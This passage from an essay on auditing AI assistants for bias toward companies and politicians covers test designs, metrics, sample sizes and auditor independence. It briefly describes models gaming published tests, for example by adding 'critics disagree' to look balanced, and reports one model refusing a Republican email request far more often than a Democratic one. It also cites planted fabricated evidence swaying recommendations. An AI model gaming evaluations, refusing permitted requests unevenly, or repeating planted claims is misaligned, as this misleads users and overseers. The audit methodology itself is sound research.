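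OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers from 0 (best) to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, of which o3 scored worst at 0.138. Emotionally charged liberal questions produced the least objective answers.

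OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but it points out that most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. An average over all traffic would be even less informative about a boiler maker like Pellworth, because ChatGPT could describe the company unfairly every time without visibly changing the figure.

OpenAI left web search out of its test because search involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. That is reasonable for measuring a model's own slant, but organizations have the most opportunity to influence an answer through retrieval. A model could do very well on this test and still repeat the press releases it finds.

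### Why swapping names is not enough

Paired Prompts works because each side of a political argument has an equal claim to a well-written essay, whereas organizations don't have an equal claim to a good review. If Pellworth has had one recall in ten years and Corrick has had four, an assistant that describes both with the same warmth is unfair to Pellworth. Political tests have a similar problem. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which models that concentrated on factual accuracy appeared biased when the facts favored one side.

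Swapping names does work when the right answer doesn't depend on the name. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and varied which company the user might invest in, which shouldn't affect the probability. All three Claude models tested gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 showed no such bias toward OpenAI, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 1.2% higher when the company was Google. The test used only three wordings of the question, so the result may not carry over to other questions about the developers.

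The answers to most questions about an organization depend on which organization it is. Whether Pellworth's boilers leak, for example, depends on Pellworth, so an auditor has to find another way to hold the organization's record constant.

### Three designs

An auditor can invent two companies and give them identical test results, customer reviews and recall notices, changing only the company's name. To one file she can add a detail that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as that the company once sued an AI developer. She should put each company first half the time, because the order of documents can change a ranking more than their content does. Any consistent difference in the answers must then come from the name or the added detail, since the companies are invented and their files are otherwise identical.

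This design gives her the most control, but it can't detect a bias toward a real company that the model absorbed in training. To detect that, she needs real organizations with similar documented records. She might pair Pellworth with a manufacturer of about the same size that scored about as well in independent tests and had one similarly serious recall. She should settle the list of facts before she reads any answers, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards why two companies weren't comparable.

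The same approach works for politicians. Suppose two senators from different parties have each paid a fine for a late financial disclosure and missed about the same share of votes. If an assistant mentions the fine in 80% of answers about one senator and 50% of answers about the other, the gap could reflect party bias, but it could also arise because one fine had more press coverage. Forty such pairs would be much better evidence. The number of pairs matters more than the number of questions about each senator when making a claim about how an assistant treats parties.

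A third option is to compare the assistant's answers about an organization with and without its lobbying material. The auditor records the documents that the assistant retrieves for a question and marks those that the organization or its agents wrote, paid for or planted. She then has the assistant answer once with all the documents and once without the marked ones. In the boiler search from the previous section, she would remove Pellworth's product page and the ten trade articles that copied its press release, and keep the other four pages. She should replace the removed pages with eleven neutral articles about heating, since otherwise the answer might change only because the assistant had less to read.

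Pellworth's record is the same in both runs, so this design comes closest to measuring the effect of its lobbying. The other two designs can reveal unfair treatment but not who caused it. Marking the documents correctly is difficult. If the auditor mistakes a planted article for independent journalism, the article stays in both runs, which will usually make the lobbying look less effective than it was. Having two people mark the documents separately would catch some of these mistakes.

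### What to count

The auditor needs several measures, because an organization can gain on one while another stays the same.

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Answers that name the organization ÷ all answers | A mention may be a warning |
| Rank | Average of 1 ÷ the organization's place, counting 0 when it is absent | Whether the place is deserved |
| Tone (favorable rate) | Answers with a favorable overall verdict ÷ all answers | Criticism that the answer leaves out |
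| Material criticism | Answers that report a listed criticism ÷ answers in which it matters | How much space the criticism gets |
| Refusal | Answers that decline or contain nothing specific ÷ all answers | Equal refusal to discuss either of two organizations |

The rank measure is the *mean reciprocal rank*. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted it from research on search engines. If Pellworth comes first in two of ten answers, second in four and is absent from the other four, its score is (2 × 1 + 4 × ½) ÷ 10 = 0.4. In that study, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every list of cordless drills, so their mention rates were identical, and only the rank measure showed that DeWalt consistently did best.

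Malthouse and colleagues also recommend listing the competing organizations before asking the model anything. They drew most of their list from market data and found that well-known brands such as Craftsman drills and L.L.Bean hiking jackets never appeared in answers to the simplest prompts. An auditor who built her list from the model's answers couldn't tell that a company was missing.

The auditor should also list in advance the criticisms that would change the user's decision. For Pellworth, the list would include the 2024 recall. A vague answer such as "some customers have reported issues" should count as a refusal, not as reporting the recall. This rule addresses the problem that divided the graders over Llama 4.

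Human and model graders may be biased for or against the organizations. Replacing each name with "Company A" before grading helps, although the rest of the text can still reveal the company. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) removed all the names from real product pages and asked four models to guess the brand. The models were right 38% of the time.

### Calculating the lobbying effect

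Nobody can observe the lobbying effect directly in ordinary use, but the with-and-without design produces an estimate of it:

lobbying effect = favorable rate with the lobbying material − favorable rate without it.

If 60% of answers about Pellworth are favorable with the material and 50% without it, the lobbying effect is 10 percentage points. This measures only the effect of documents that the assistant reads before answering. Any influence Pellworth gained through training data, or by complaining to the developer, is present in both runs and cancels out, so a result of zero doesn't prove that its lobbying had no influence.

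Part of a positive result may be deserved if, for example, the removed documents included a genuine safety certificate. The auditor can measure the deserved part with another run that restores only the claims that independent evidence supports. Suppose the favorable rate is 50% with no lobbying material, 57% with the supported claims and 60% with everything. Then seven points of the ten-point increase come from information that users should have, and the other three come from unsupported claims or repetition.

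She should do the same subtraction for material criticism. If the recall appears in 90% of answers without the lobbying material and 65% with it, the lobbying material has removed the recall from a quarter of all answers. That would be a serious finding even if the favorable rate hadn't changed.

### How many questions an audit needs

Chance alone can produce a difference between two runs, so the auditor has to decide beforehand how many questions to ask. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. These correspond to the figures 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula. To tell a favorable rate of 60% from one of 50%, she needs

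(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

independent questions in each arm, meaning 385 with the lobbying material and 385 without it. Smaller effects cost much more to detect. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 in each arm.

Asking one question 385 times doesn't satisfy this requirement, because it shows only how the assistant answers that question. Suppose the auditor instead writes 39 questions and asks each ten times, for 390 answers per arm. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, those 390 answers contain about as much information as 390 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 71 independent ones. She would then detect the ten-point effect less than a quarter of the time.

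An auditor can use fewer questions if she asks the same ones with and without the lobbying material and checks which verdicts change. If the material turns 14% of the verdicts favorable and 4% unfavorable, the net effect is ten points, and about 140 questions are enough. She won't know those percentages in advance, so planning for 385 is safer.

Large published answer counts often come from few questions. Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers about brands from 80 shopping questions, and they based their margins of error on the questions rather than the answers. Malthouse and colleagues collected 1,200 lists for simple product requests by filling five different products into one sentence and putting each version to six models, 40 times per model. Those lists measure how much the answers to that sentence vary, but another wording might bring up different brands.

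The questions should also resemble the ones people ask. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations found that people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. They more often asked where candidates stood. But according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), users were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests. An audit of Senate candidates should therefore consist mostly of factual questions, while an audit of local judges should also include requests for a recommendation. Auditors should pay particular attention to local candidates, who tend to get little press coverage, so a few planted pages could make up most of what the assistant reads about them.

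### What studies of brands and politicians have found

Researchers have tested several times whether a famous name helps when the evidence is the same. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash sets of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices, reviews and descriptions. One product in each set had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

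The preference was complete but weak, and brand names mostly served to break ties. In head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand won half the time once its rating was 0.075 of a star higher. In a larger experiment with 14,395 trials, ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings, list position 6.5%, and brand 1.2%.

Monaco and colleagues found a smaller advantage with a more realistic test. Using 24 shopping questions from the Italian market, they had four models rank five real product pages and changed only the names on one page. On average, that page ranked 0.44 places higher under its real brand (3.21) than under an invented one (3.65). This result differs from Chu and Hou's partly because the two teams measured different things. If a model has to pick one winner from ten identical products, even a slight preference can decide every trial.

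Neither experiment shows that the models were unfair. A model may have read thousands of reviews of CeraVe in training and nothing about an invented brand, and a careful shopper would also prefer the brand with a track record. Monaco and colleagues found no significant difference between a better-known and a less-known real brand on the same page, so the models seem to penalize unknown names more than they reward fame. This penalty would apply to a firm like Tarn Heating however good its boilers are, and an auditor who compared only established companies would miss it.

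Studies of ordinary answers seem at first to disagree about whether models favor popular brands. Monaco and colleagues studied 19,200 answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity, and found that the most popular fifth of brands got 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand. Web search did not reduce the gap. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with search off and 0.89 more with it on. Malthouse and colleagues, however, found little sign that models favor popular brands.

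Monaco and colleagues measured a brand's popularity by counting Google searches for its name, while Malthouse and colleagues used a brand-salience score from the research firm Kantar. When Malthouse and colleagues also looked at Google searches, search volume was the best predictor of a brand's rank. In both studies, then, models tended to recommend the brands people search for. Neither study measured quality, so they can't show whether those brands are better.

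Both teams also found that describing the buyer changes the results. Monaco and colleagues saw the advantage of popular brands shrink when they described a buyer's budget and experience. In Malthouse and colleagues' study, Craftsman drills rose from 0% to 35.4% of lists when the prompts described what the user needed, though L.L.Bean jackets reached only 5.4%. An audit that asks only for "the best boiler" would therefore probably overstate how often assistants ignore less famous firms.

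*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) concludes that, when recommending investments, models favor companies with high media exposure over those with solid business fundamentals. If so, publicity can affect where people invest as well as what they buy.

Chu and Hou also ran something close to a with-and-without test. They added marketing copy to an invented brand's listing and left the specifications identical. The invented brand won about 4% of the time without the copy and 73% of the time when the copy included fabricated clinical evidence. Claims that stock was running out raised the figure only to about 12%. The fabricated evidence succeeded 55% of the time on Claude, 69% on GPT and 99% on Gemini. These were short listings with nothing else to separate the products, so the effect would probably be much smaller for Pellworth, in a market full of independent tests.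 When Monaco and colleagues rewrote pages without changing any facts, the pages gained only about 0.02 of a place.

There is less evidence about politicians, because the main political tests compare positions and parties more than named people. In The Stochastic Parrot's test, GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version of a request for an email in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But all twenty attempts used the same pair of requests, so they show that Luna treated the two versions of this email unequally and are only weak evidence of how it treats the parties in general.

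### Who should run the audits

Developers are in the best position to run an audit and have the most to gain from a favorable result. They can see every document the assistant retrieved, keep the model unchanged during the test, and rerun a question with any document removed. Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions so that others can repeat its test, which is a safeguard. But a developer chooses what to test, and may leave out parts of its product that could embarrass it.

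Regulators can demand records that developers want to keep private. They can reasonably audit how assistants describe boiler makers, but because they work for politicians, they are poor auditors of how assistants describe politicians. Missouri's attorney general, who demanded internal records after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last on antisemitism, would have been an unconvincing judge of whether the ranking was fair. A government could instead require developers to give independent auditors access, and let those auditors choose the questions and grade the answers.

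Academics usually have no stake in how an assistant describes Pellworth, and they publish their methods. Their main problem is access. Monaco and colleagues couldn't verify 24.9% of Gemini's brand mentions against its sources because they couldn't read some of those sources. Of the three engines they tested, only GPT returned its searches in the order it had made them. Malthouse and colleagues used the developers' programming interfaces with search switched off, so their results may differ from what people see in the apps.

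Companies that track AI visibility may have the most data because they question assistants constantly, but they sell their services to the organizations they measure. Pellworth will pay to learn that assistants underrate it, and may pay again to see its score rise. It has no reason to pay for a report that the answers are too favorable because they omit its recall. These companies could help an independent auditor by supplying raw answers, provided they disclose their clients and how they chose the questions, but they shouldn't decide whether an assistant is fair.

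The most credible auditor would probably be a university or nonprofit group that takes no money from the organizations it audits and gets access from the developer. Auditors would need to know the exact version of the model, any standing instructions it had, and every document it retrieved, including those it didn't cite. They would also need a way to remove chosen documents and run the question again. Without that, they could paste the documents into the prompt themselves, which is easier but doesn't test the search. The developer should see the results before publication so that it can point out errors, but it shouldn't be able to block publication.

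### How published tests get gamed

Once an auditor publishes her questions, a developer may train its model on them, even by accident if its training data includes the page they appear on. A score of 99% could then mean that the model is even-handed or that it has learned this particular test. To find out, the auditor can keep some questions of the same kind secret. If a model scores 99% on the published questions and 90% on the secret ones, 90% is the better estimate of its even-handedness. After each round, she can release the secret questions so that others can check her work, and write new ones for the next round.

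A model can also learn to look balanced without being so. Adding "critics disagree" to every answer would raise its score for opposing perspectives without informing the user. The measure of material criticism is harder to fake because the answer has to include the specific criticism, such as a product recall.

Organizations have reasons to game an audit. If Pellworth learns that the auditor will ask about quiet boilers for small flats, it can publish a page on that subject the week before. The auditor should therefore keep the questions and the names of the organizations private until she has collected the answers.

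Audits can also do harm. Researchers have posted invented products and claims on live websites to see whether assistants would repeat them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, some services kept citing the articles after the team had deleted them. Auditors can avoid this risk by giving the documents to the assistant directly or putting them in a private search index.

Any false claims should be about invented companies, because a fake recall notice for a real manufacturer could drive away its customers if it leaked. The auditor should also check that the invented names don't belong to anyone. Chu and Hou searched the web for each of theirs and tested whether models recognized it. The claims should be trivial enough to do no harm if they leak, so a claim about a boiler's noise level is safer than one about a cure for a disease.

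A private test can't show whether an assistant would have found the lobbying material on its own. To learn that without publishing anything herself, the auditor can ask ordinary questions about real organizations and record which of their existing pages the assistant retrieves.
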